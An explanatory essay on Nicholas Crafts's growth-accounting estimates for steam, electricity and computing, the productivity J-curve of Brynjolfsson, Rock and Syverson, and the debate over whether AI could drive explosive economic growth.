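# Nicholas Crafts's economic history and forecasts of explosive growth from AI

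## What Crafts measured, and what he expected of AI

Nicholas Crafts (1949–2023) was a British economic historian who measured how much steam, electricity and computing added to economic growth, and when. He taught at Leeds, the London School of Economics, Warwick and finally Sussex. Broadberry and Hatton (2024), in *Crafts, Nicholas, 1949-2023*, rank him first among the British economic historians of his generation. He made his name with work on the Industrial Revolution, the spread of machine production in Britain between about 1760 and 1850. In his 1985 book, *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, he argued that growth accelerated gradually, rather than in the sudden take-off historians used to describe. Former colleagues writing in the Economic History Society's *A tribute* (2023) thought this was perhaps his most important contribution.

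Economists now disagree about how soon artificial intelligence will raise output, and by how much. Some expect a gain barely visible in the statistics. Others think explosive growth is possible, with world output growing by more than 30% a year. In a 2021 article, Crafts compared AI with technologies whose effects he had already measured. He expected large gains from AI after a delay, though a shorter one than with steam or electricity.

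### The method

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples. The definition implies some delay, because a technology with a lot of room to improve starts out poor.

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It can rise through capital deepening, which means that each worker has more capital to work with. For example, a weaver can make more cloth with two looms than with one. Labour productivity can also rise because somebody finds a better way to run the same loom for the same hours. That gain appears in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined. TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

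Growth accounting is the method that divides growth into the contributions of labour, capital and TFP. It starts from an equation for output, *Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is TFP. In competitive markets capital earns what it adds to output, so the exponent α equals capital's share of national income, written *s*. The growth of labour productivity then splits in two:

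growth of *Y/L* = *s* × growth of *K/L* + growth of *A*

For nineteenth-century Britain Crafts set *s* at 0.4, so 1% more capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.4%.

To isolate a single technology he borrowed a refinement that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, had devised for computers. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied it to steam engines and railways:

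contribution = (*s*ₜ × growth of *K*ₜ/*L*) + (*w*ₜ × growth of *A*ₜ)

Here *K*ₜ is the capital that embodies the technology, such as engines or computers, and *s*ₜ is the share of national income that its owners receive. In the second bracket, *w*ₜ is the share of the economy's output that comes from the sector producing the technology, and *A*ₜ is that sector's TFP.

Even very rapid progress in a technology adds little to national growth until the technology is a sizeable part of the economy, because growth accounting weights its contribution by its share of output or income. If a new industry accounts for 2% of output and its TFP grows by 10% a year, it adds 2% × 10%, or 0.2 percentage points, to national productivity growth. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) put TFP growth among American computer makers at 11.4% a year between 1974 and 1990. They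 produced 1.1% of output, so their contribution was 0.13 points. The stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year over the same period, and its owners received 1.0% of national income from it, which added another 0.29 points.

Two features of the method affect how reliable its results are. First, the estimates are gross, meaning that they count everything a technology's capital produced as the technology's contribution, although investors without steam engines to buy would have put some of their money into something else. Second, the formula leaves out spillovers, the gains that firms get from using a technology beyond what they pay for it. For example, a factory owner may gain a good deal by rearranging the whole plant around electric motors. Historians have to estimate such gains separately.

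### Steam, electricity and computing compared

Crafts gives the fullest version of the comparison in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, a set of lecture slides from 2018 that draws on a paper he published in 2015. All figures are percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

| Technology | Period | Total contribution | From capital deepening | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
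| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| | 1919–1929, with spillovers | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Computing and communications (US) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

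Multiplying each annual figure by the length of its period gives total gains, which arrived at very different speeds. Steam raised British labour productivity by about 1% in total between 1760 and 1830, and added roughly 25 percentage points over the whole period from 1760 to 1910. Computing added about 35 points in 38 years, and at its early rate it took about fifteen months to match steam's gain from 1760 to 1830. Electricity added about 11 points over thirty years, or 14 with spillovers.

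The comparison somewhat favors computing. Companies were buying computers in the 1950s, so a count that begins in 1974 leaves out the years when computers contributed least, whereas the count for steam begins before James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for the machines' growing power, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimated in 2001 that this adjustment raised computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. Without it, he thought, computing before 1995 would still have contributed far more than steam, but only about as much as electricity.

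Crafts also revised his estimates. In 2003 he put steam's contribution for 1870–1910 at 0.21 points, a third lower than in the table. His estimate for electricity in the 1920s instead fell, from 0.98 points in 2001 to 0.64 later. These revisions don't change the finding that steam contributed almost nothing before 1830. Crafts had already concluded more generally, in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002), that each new technology has taken less time than the last to produce significant gains.

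That conclusion changed how Crafts read the economist Robert Solow's famous 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts estimated that computing was then adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, more than steam ever had. He argued that the puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. The 2018 slides add a point that forecasters tend to miss: a general-purpose technology can have a large cumulative effect without ever raising the national growth rate very much, as steam did.

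### Why the gains came late

Steam power was slow to have an effect because early engines were inefficient. Before Watt, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's design cut that to 12.5 pounds, but steam was still too expensive for most users, who had water power. High-pressure steam does far more work for the same fuel, but it needs a boiler that will not burst. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Crafts dates their usefulness in textile mills to the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The theory of heat did not explain why high pressure saved coal until after 1850. Coal consumption per horsepower-hour fell to 5 pounds by the middle of the century and to 2 pounds by its end.

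Steam power became cheaper as engines used less coal. In a typical Manchester mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Britain had about 165,000 steam horsepower in 1830, no more than it got from water, and over two million by 1870. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of it, while farming and most services had hardly any. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

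Electricity was held back by a different problem, the layout of factories. Thomas Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882, but the large effect on American productivity came some forty years later. The motors worked well enough in the meantime, but owners had built their factories around a central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own motor, a manufacturer could lay out the plant to suit the flow of work, and this happened widely only in the 1920s. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–1929.

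Electricity's share of that jump is the least certain number in the comparison. Crafts relied on a statistical study by Paul David and Gavin Wright, which found that productivity accelerated more in industries that adopted individual motors faster. The study implied that electricity contributed 2.4 points a year in manufacturing, or about 0.7 in the economy as a whole. The later table implies roughly half as much. The calculated size of electricity's 1920s boom therefore depends heavily on an estimate of reorganisation, a form of intangible capital that official statistics mostly miss.

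### The dispute over a slow Industrial Revolution

All of this depends on the claim that British growth before 1830 was slow, which some historians rejected. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national averages hid an upheaval in particular industries and regions. They also doubted the averages themselves, because Crafts and his collaborator Knick Harley had little evidence for services and had left out industries such as glass, pottery and chemicals, where methods were changing fast. A few years later, Peter Temin argued that if progress had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain would not have exported so many other manufactures.

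Crafts did not dispute the upheaval in cotton. His slides show the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton falling from 2,000 hours in 1780 to 135 in 1825. Between 1800 and 1830 output per worker in cotton textiles grew by 3.4% a year, while output per head in the whole economy grew by 0.3%. He again argued that the fast-growing industries were too small a share of the economy to raise the total much. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851. In the 2002 paper he credited a few modernised sectors (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways) with 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth between 1780 and 1860. These sectors produced most of the growth, but the total was still small. Harley and Crafts replied to Temin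 with a model of trade in which a crowded country with limited farmland exports a wide range of manufactures to pay for food, whether or not all of those industries are advancing quickly.

Crafts's second and stronger defence came from incomes. Somebody must receive any gain in TFP as wages, profits or rent, so a historian can estimate TFP growth from incomes without using the output figures. For 1800–1830 Crafts got 0.54% a year this way and 0.38% from output, both far below the 1.3% that historians accepted around 1980. Some doubt remains because both methods use the same price index, and if that index misses better or new goods, both will understate growth.

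Slow growth was also a bigger achievement than it sounds. Britain's population grew so fast between 1770 and 1820 that real wages would have fallen by about 25% if earlier patterns had held, but they rose by 12%.

### What he expected of AI

By 2018 American productivity growth had been weak for over a decade, and statistical estimates of its trend suggested it would stay weak. In his slides Crafts warned against trusting these estimates. Similar methods would have produced a gloomy forecast in 1992, which would have been badly wrong because computing's contribution then roughly doubled. A low trend therefore cannot rule out a boom, though this is no reason to expect one. The forecasts Crafts compared put TFP growth at between 0.4% and 2.0% a year, so even the most optimistic did not predict explosive growth.

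Crafts applied the historical record to AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). In remarks quoted in the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he thought it "highly likely" that people would come to see AI as a classic general-purpose technology. He therefore expected a lag while the technology improved, firms reorganised and made complementary investments, and people learned to use it.

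He expected this lag to be shorter than the earlier ones, with AI significantly affecting productivity in a "not-too-distant future". He argued that Western societies had become better at exploiting new technology through stronger science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets. Computing had already raised productivity relatively quickly, and machine-learning systems should advance rapidly because they are designed to improve themselves. These reasons apply most directly to delays like steam's, where the machine itself needed work, and less to delays like electricity's, where the machine already worked but firms had to rebuild around it.

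In the most far-reaching part of the article, Crafts discusses AI as a method of invention. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, had suggested that AI might matter more in this role than by making the existing economy more efficient. Crafts saw a precedent in the Industrial Revolution, which he thought was essentially a new method of invention that led to faster technological progress in the long run. Following the historian Joel Mokyr, he held that the growing use of scientific methods had kept this burst of innovation from dying out as earlier ones had. He concluded that AI may be the basis of a Fourth Industrial Revolution if it raises the productivity of research.

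Crafts's table may be a poor guide to what a method of invention can do, because its formula counts only a technology's capital and progress in the sector that makes it. If AI helps a chemist find a better battery, the gain appears, perhaps years later, as TFP growth in the battery industry, not in the entry for AI. Even so, the British precedent is modest, since TFP growth roughly doubled after 1830 but was still only 0.6% to 0.8% a year.

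Crafts was also hopeful about AI's effect on work. He denied that the Industrial Revolution was a precedent for technology making workers poorer, since wages had stagnated mainly because productivity grew slowly. Some trades did suffer terribly, and the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. He wanted governments to help displaced workers move to other jobs, and he warned that optimism about AI was no excuse for neglecting other causes of weak productivity, such as declining competition.

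In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Crafts returned to the subject in an Academy of Social Sciences podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and the next Industrial Revolution with Professor Nicholas Crafts* (2023), in an interview with the journalist Will Hutton. According to the published description, the conversation ends with how AI could bring about a new industrial revolution. Crafts died on 6 October that year.

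## The productivity J-curve, and where it differs from Crafts

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson also expect AI to raise productivity after a delay. They add the claim that official statistics understate productivity growth while firms are reorganising around a new technology, and overstate it later. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve because the error dips and then climbs.

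### Four explanations for slow growth

In 2017 the three economists were trying to explain a contrast. Computers had begun to match people at labelling photographs and recognising speech, yet American labour productivity growth had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016. Productivity had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries they checked. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, weighed four explanations:

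- **False hopes.** AI might disappoint, as nuclear power did. They thought it too early to say so, because technologies that already existed could make a visible difference. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, for example, labour productivity would rise by 1.7%.
- **Mismeasurement.** Statistics might miss the value of free products such as social networks. But they missed much of the value of earlier inventions too, and several studies had found this error too small to explain the slowdown.
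- **Concentrated gains.** A few firms might be capturing the benefits and wasting resources in fighting over them, as in online advertising. Leading firms were indeed pulling away from the rest, but that does not prove that the waste cancelled out the gains.
- **Lags.** It takes time to install enough of a technology to matter, and more time to invent the products and working methods that make it useful.

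They favoured lags as the explanation, which would mean that the optimists were right about the technology even though the pessimists were right about the statistics. Online shopping, for example, accounted for 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, amid great excitement, and was only approaching 10% almost two decades later. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had also found in 2003 that the productivity gains from a firm's computers peaked after about seven years. They also argued that slow recent growth was no reason for pessimism about the future, because growth in one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next.

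### How the J-curve works

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year, so its annual sales are $10 million. It adopts an AI system, whose cost we ignore here, and takes ten workers off production for a year to clean up data, write software and retrain their colleagues. Sales fall to $9 million. A statistician who counts workers, machines and sales will record a 10% fall in productivity. But those ten workers have built something worth $1 million to the firm, and neither its accounts nor the national statistics include it.

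The next year all 100 workers return to production, and the new way of working adds $200,000 to sales, which reach $10.2 million. The statistician records a 13.3% jump with no extra labour or machinery, and attributes it to TFP. True TFP has not changed, because the firm turned some labour into an asset and then earned a return on it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error as an equation:

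measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (*c* × growth of hidden capital) − (*i* × growth of hidden investment)

Hidden capital is the intangible capital that statistics miss, and hidden investment is what firms spend to build it. *c* is what the hidden capital earns and *i* is the hidden investment, both as shares of measured output. Each product is the year's change in dollars divided by measured output. In the first year, hidden investment rises from zero to $1 million on output of $10 million, an error of −10%. In the second year, it falls back to zero, which adds $1 million to a base of $9 million, or 11.1%. The $200,000 that the hidden capital earns adds the other 2.2%.

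Most of the upswing in this example comes from the firm finishing its reorganisation. In a whole economy the upswing can start sooner, while hidden investment is still rising, if its growth has slowed enough. Once hidden investment and hidden capital grow at the same steady rate, the error in measured growth disappears.

### The estimates

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) use stock market values to estimate the value of assets that nobody records. They reason that if a dollar of recorded investment goes with $10 of market value, the other $9 reflects unrecorded assets and the cost of putting the investment to work.

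Each dollar of research and development was associated with two to three dollars of market value. This barely affected measured productivity, because companies had been investing in research steadily for decades. The authors lacked company-level data for software and hardware, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar invested, a little below an earlier estimate of about $12 that had a wide margin of error. On that assumption, adjusting for software put the level of American TFP 18.2% above the official figure at the start of 2017, and adjusting for hardware put it 4.4% above at the end of 2016. Software was still in the dip of the J-curve. Hardware investment had slowed enough for the upswing to begin, and official statistics overstated TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016.

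Those figures come from the first version of the paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later lowered their combined estimates, from 15.9% to 11.3% for the end of 2004 and from 22% to 15.9% for the end of 2017. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's journal article, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), also gives 15.9% for the end of 2017. All of these estimates depend on the assumption that investors price companies correctly. If share prices are in a bubble, the method will count some of the bubble as hidden capital.

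Hidden capital also does not explain the slowdown that prompted the research. In the 2018 version, corrected TFP growth fell from 2.53% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.85% in 2005–2017. Official TFP growth fell by less, from 1.63% to 0.40%.

The authors made only a rough calculation for AI itself. Companies had recorded $26–39 billion of AI investment in 2016. To account for the whole slowdown in American GDP growth, companies would have needed to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each of those dollars. The authors found this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies were spending far less on AI. In the revised paper, they call AI's effect on measured productivity "small but growing".

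### Two readings of the Solow paradox

Crafts also expected firms to need complementary investments, but he attributed most of the delay to slow improvement, slow adoption and the technology's small initial share of the economy. On that view, low early productivity figures are roughly correct, and the Solow paradox arose largely because people expected results too early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of this explanation, noting that computers reached their long-run share of about 5% of business equipment only in the late 1980s, up from half that level ten years before.

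Crafts better explains the period Solow was describing in 1987, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the errors from software and hardware became noticeable only in the 1990s. At the end of that decade, the error from software hid about 1.6 percentage points of annual TFP growth. Measured productivity was booming at the time, so an economy can be in the dip of a J-curve without a visible slump.

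The J-curve exposes a weakness in growth accounting, which leaves out capital that nobody has measured. When a manufacturer spent a year redesigning a plant around electric motors, the redesign was counted as neither output nor capital, so its later returns showed up as TFP. Crafts treated such gains as spillovers, and in 2001 he said that some of the spillovers from computing had probably "eluded measurement". The most detailed study he could find, of American industries between 1974 and 1991, had found no effect of computer investment on TFP. The contribution of TFP outside computer and chip production then rose from 0.51 percentage points a year in 1974–1995 to 1.13 in 1996–2000. Crafts suspected that spillovers caused a significant part of this acceleration, though nobody had been able to say how much.

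On the J-curve view, some of that gain is the return on reorganisation that firms had paid for years earlier. Unlike a spillover, which comes free, this hidden capital has to be paid for. If firms did pay for the gain, growth accounting overstates productivity growth in the boom years and understates it in the years before them.

The two accounts also predict different things for a firm that adopts AI. Crafts's explanation requires only that early gains be small, whereas the J-curve implies that measured productivity will fall first and recover later.

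### What happened when factories adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, tested this with the US Census Bureau in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using surveys of how manufacturers used AI in 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were less productive, with TFP 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in an index of AI use. The researchers then tried to isolate cause and effect by looking at plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44% for those plants. They warn that this figure does not apply to digitally advanced businesses, which would have adopted AI anyway.

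*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This makes it less likely that the correlation arose because struggling plants turned to AI as a remedy.

Adopters also recovered, at least those that survived. In younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Firms that used more AI also added workers over those four years, while manufacturing as a whole cut them. The data do not show when a typical adopter breaks even.

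This is a J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to real disruption and "not just mismeasurement". Half-finished goods piled up, and plants bought robots and shed workers. About half of the TFP loss at older plants was associated with their abandoning management routines that had worked well. Those routines were a hidden asset, so the older plants were partly destroying the kind of asset that the ten workers in the example above spend a year building.

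The surveys also support Crafts's explanation. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and the obstacles they cited most often were the lack of a suitable use and cost, which was an obstacle for early steam engines too. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they do not show how much disruption newer systems cause.

### Has the upswing begun?

American labour productivity has grown faster since then. It grew 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group, and 2.1% in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The latest official figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. All of these rates are above the 1.3% average of 2005–2016, but only the 2024 rate is above the 2.8% of the computer boom.

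US productivity growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter's figure to be conclusive. The annualised rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised estimate, and 1.8% in the fourth. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 3.6% for that quarter.

The timing of these figures makes them hard to read as the upswing of an AI J-curve. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Crafts and the J-curve economists both expect a lag before a new technology raises productivity, so an effect that quick would contradict them both. The returns could instead be coming from software and machine learning that firms installed in the 2010s.

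Investment is also still growing rapidly. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that spending on information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and on software at 9.6%. If firms' hidden investment is growing as quickly, the equation puts the United States in the dip, as in the late 1990s, and true TFP growth is higher than the official figures imply. If most of the money is going into data centres while ordinary firms reorganise very little, the J-curve explains less of current growth.

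The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. That may be right, but it wouldn't show that TFP rose, because the official figures measure labour productivity, which capital deepening also raises.

Strong demand is another possible explanation. The Productivity Institute reports that output grew at an annual rate of 5.4% in the same quarter, while hours worked grew at only 0.5%. Firms can achieve that for a while by working their existing staff and machines harder. Crafts noted in 2001 that some economists explained part of the late-1990s boom this way, and he thought it was too soon to judge. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the economist Andrew Husby, who credits the AI buildout with supporting GDP growth but does not consider it the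 only driver.

Labour productivity in manufacturing, where the evidence for a J-curve in individual firms is best, has barely accelerated. It grew by 0.3% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, and at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The faster growth is real, but we cannot tell from these figures how much of it AI caused. A few good years are also a poor guide to the next decade, for the same reason that the weak years before 2017 were.

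Neither view by itself sets an upper limit on eventual growth. Crafts's formula doesn't limit how large a technology's share of the economy can become or how fast the technology can improve. The J-curve equation describes the gap between measured and true growth but doesn't constrain the true rate. The gains that Brynjolfsson and colleagues sketched from self-driving vehicles come to only 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade, but they meant this to illustrate what one existing technology could do.

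## The case for explosive growth, and how far Crafts's evidence answers it

Neither growth accounting nor the J-curve shows how fast an economy could grow if the supply of human workers no longer limited how much work it could do. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) examined whether explosive growth might begin before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) then quantified the main arguments for and against explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.

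### A workforce that can be built

Investment alone does not keep growth going, because a country can use its savings to build more machines but not more people to run them, and a weaver's fifth loom adds less than the second. If AI could do nearly all human work, companies could buy AI workers as they now buy looms. More output would pay for more AI, which would produce more output. Some of the AI would do research, making everything else more productive.

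Erdil and Besiroglu express this with two equations, one for output and one for ideas:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

growth of *A* = a constant × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^φ

*Y* is output and *A* is TFP, as in Crafts's formula. *K* now includes AI workers as well as machines, and *I* is investment in research. λ measures how much extra investment speeds up research, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth keeps accelerating if β + λ/φ is greater than 1. The best available estimate of λ/φ for the United States is about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68 for growth to keep accelerating there.

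Suppose β is 1, so that twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much. Doubling the research budget as well eventually raises *A* by about 25%, because 2^0.32 is 1.25. Output is then 2.5 times as high, which leaves more than twice as much to invest in the next round. Today's economy fails this test because saving cannot produce more people. With the exponent of 0.4 that Crafts used for capital in nineteenth-century Britain, the two exponents add up to only 0.72, so doubling both kinds of investment raises output by about 65%.

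Explosive growth may not require new ideas. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let firms buy AI workers who are as productive as the average American. Growth then depends on how much the economy saves and what an AI worker costs. They put that cost at roughly $15,000, based on estimates of the computation done by a human brain and the price of computer hardware. At that cost, an economy that saved 20% of its income would grow by 30% a year. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, the same formula would give growth of about 6%.

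None of these authors is confident that explosive growth will happen. Davidson concluded that it was "plausible but far from certain", and he thought stagnation was plausible too. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and they warn that the calculation applies economic models well outside the range of the data behind them.

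### From 1.5 points to 30%

The largest contribution in Crafts's table is the 1.5 percentage points a year that computing added in 1995–2004. Explosive growth of 30% a year would double world output in about 2.6 years. Crafts's figure measures one technology's contribution to labour productivity in one country, while the 30% is growth in total world output. Population growth and catch-up by poorer countries also raise world output, but they now add only about one point a year.

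Under Crafts's formula, explosive growth requires AI to become a very large part of the economy while it is still expanding very quickly. For example, AI would add 30 percentage points to annual growth if its owners received 60% of national income while the stock of AI per worker grew by 50% a year. The stock of early computer hardware grew at more than half that rate, but its owners received a far smaller share of income. Information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of the American economy since 1985, because falling prices have offset growing use.

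### General-purpose technology or replacement for labour

Whether that is possible depends on what kind of technology AI is. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. General-purpose technologies such as electricity transform economies gradually and unevenly, because many frictions slow them down. AI would be revolutionary if it ultimately took over human labour in most domains. Its closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Garfinkel thinks AI is already becoming a general-purpose technology and could also become a revolutionary one, so a slow start would not show whether it will become revolutionary.

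Crafts's evidence comes from steam, electricity and computing, general-purpose technologies that each took over some tasks and left the rest to people. A cotton mill with a steam engine, for example, still needed hundreds of workers. His estimates are therefore a good guide to AI as long as it works alongside people. They offer very little guidance on AI that replaces people, because no technology in his table did so.

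Sceptics can answer that nobody has seen such a technology. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, wrote that machine learning seemed nowhere near taking over general cognitive functions. That part of his case is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and a system that writes code cannot do physical work such as repairing a roof.

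### Can a new method of invention feed on itself?

Crafts thought AI might be a new method of invention, as the Industrial Revolution had been. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's growth slowly and modestly. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) also see generative AI's effect on innovation as the crucial open question. They point out that an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has one.

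Davidson's argument gives a reason the British precedent might not hold. Better methods of invention still needed inventors, and the number of inventors depended on population. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop broke down around 1880 because families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy could buy more AI systems to do research.

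The best evidence for such a loop comes from AI companies. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, did eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

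METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

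OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a second report under the same title, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model.

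Faster coding has a limited effect on research output because researchers also do other work. Anthropic had reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that if coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the research output, the square root of eight. Even this estimate assumes the new code is as good as the old.

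Faster research at one company does not by itself mean faster national growth. METR's estimate concerns benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, and a better score adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses the model to produce something. Crafts's weights also apply, so even very fast progress adds little to growth while the AI industry is a small part of the economy. For the loop to work across the whole economy, AI would have to speed up research on drugs, batteries and building methods, where experiments take time. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories and would have to wait years for one.

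### Bottlenecks and weak links

Jones's main objection is that progress in one activity makes its product cheap while everything else stays scarce. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But farming, which once produced about half of American GDP, now produces a couple of percent, so even a large improvement there hardly affects the total. Similarly, self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster, and more cars on the road might make traffic worse.

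How much this matters depends largely on one number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily an economy can use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output. Economists call these tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

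new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that currently goes on those tasks. The formula gives these multiples of current output:

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

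Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so unlimited free software would raise American output by less than 1%, and unlimited free cognitive work would raise it by less than a fifth. Davidson and Benjamin Jones disagreed about the value of σ in their exchange. Benjamin Jones estimated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by 50%. Davidson preferred a σ of two-thirds, which gives a fourfold increase. If that increase arrived within about five years, growth would be 30% a year, but it would then slow down unless AI moved on to the remaining tasks.

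Automation still matters when weak links limit growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would have been lost. The gain comes from moving work to machines, which have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. It is also unfair to say that economists ignore powerful AI. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones considers machines that can do every human task and finds it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds that the large gains will be delayed because the vast majority of weak links have to be eliminated first.

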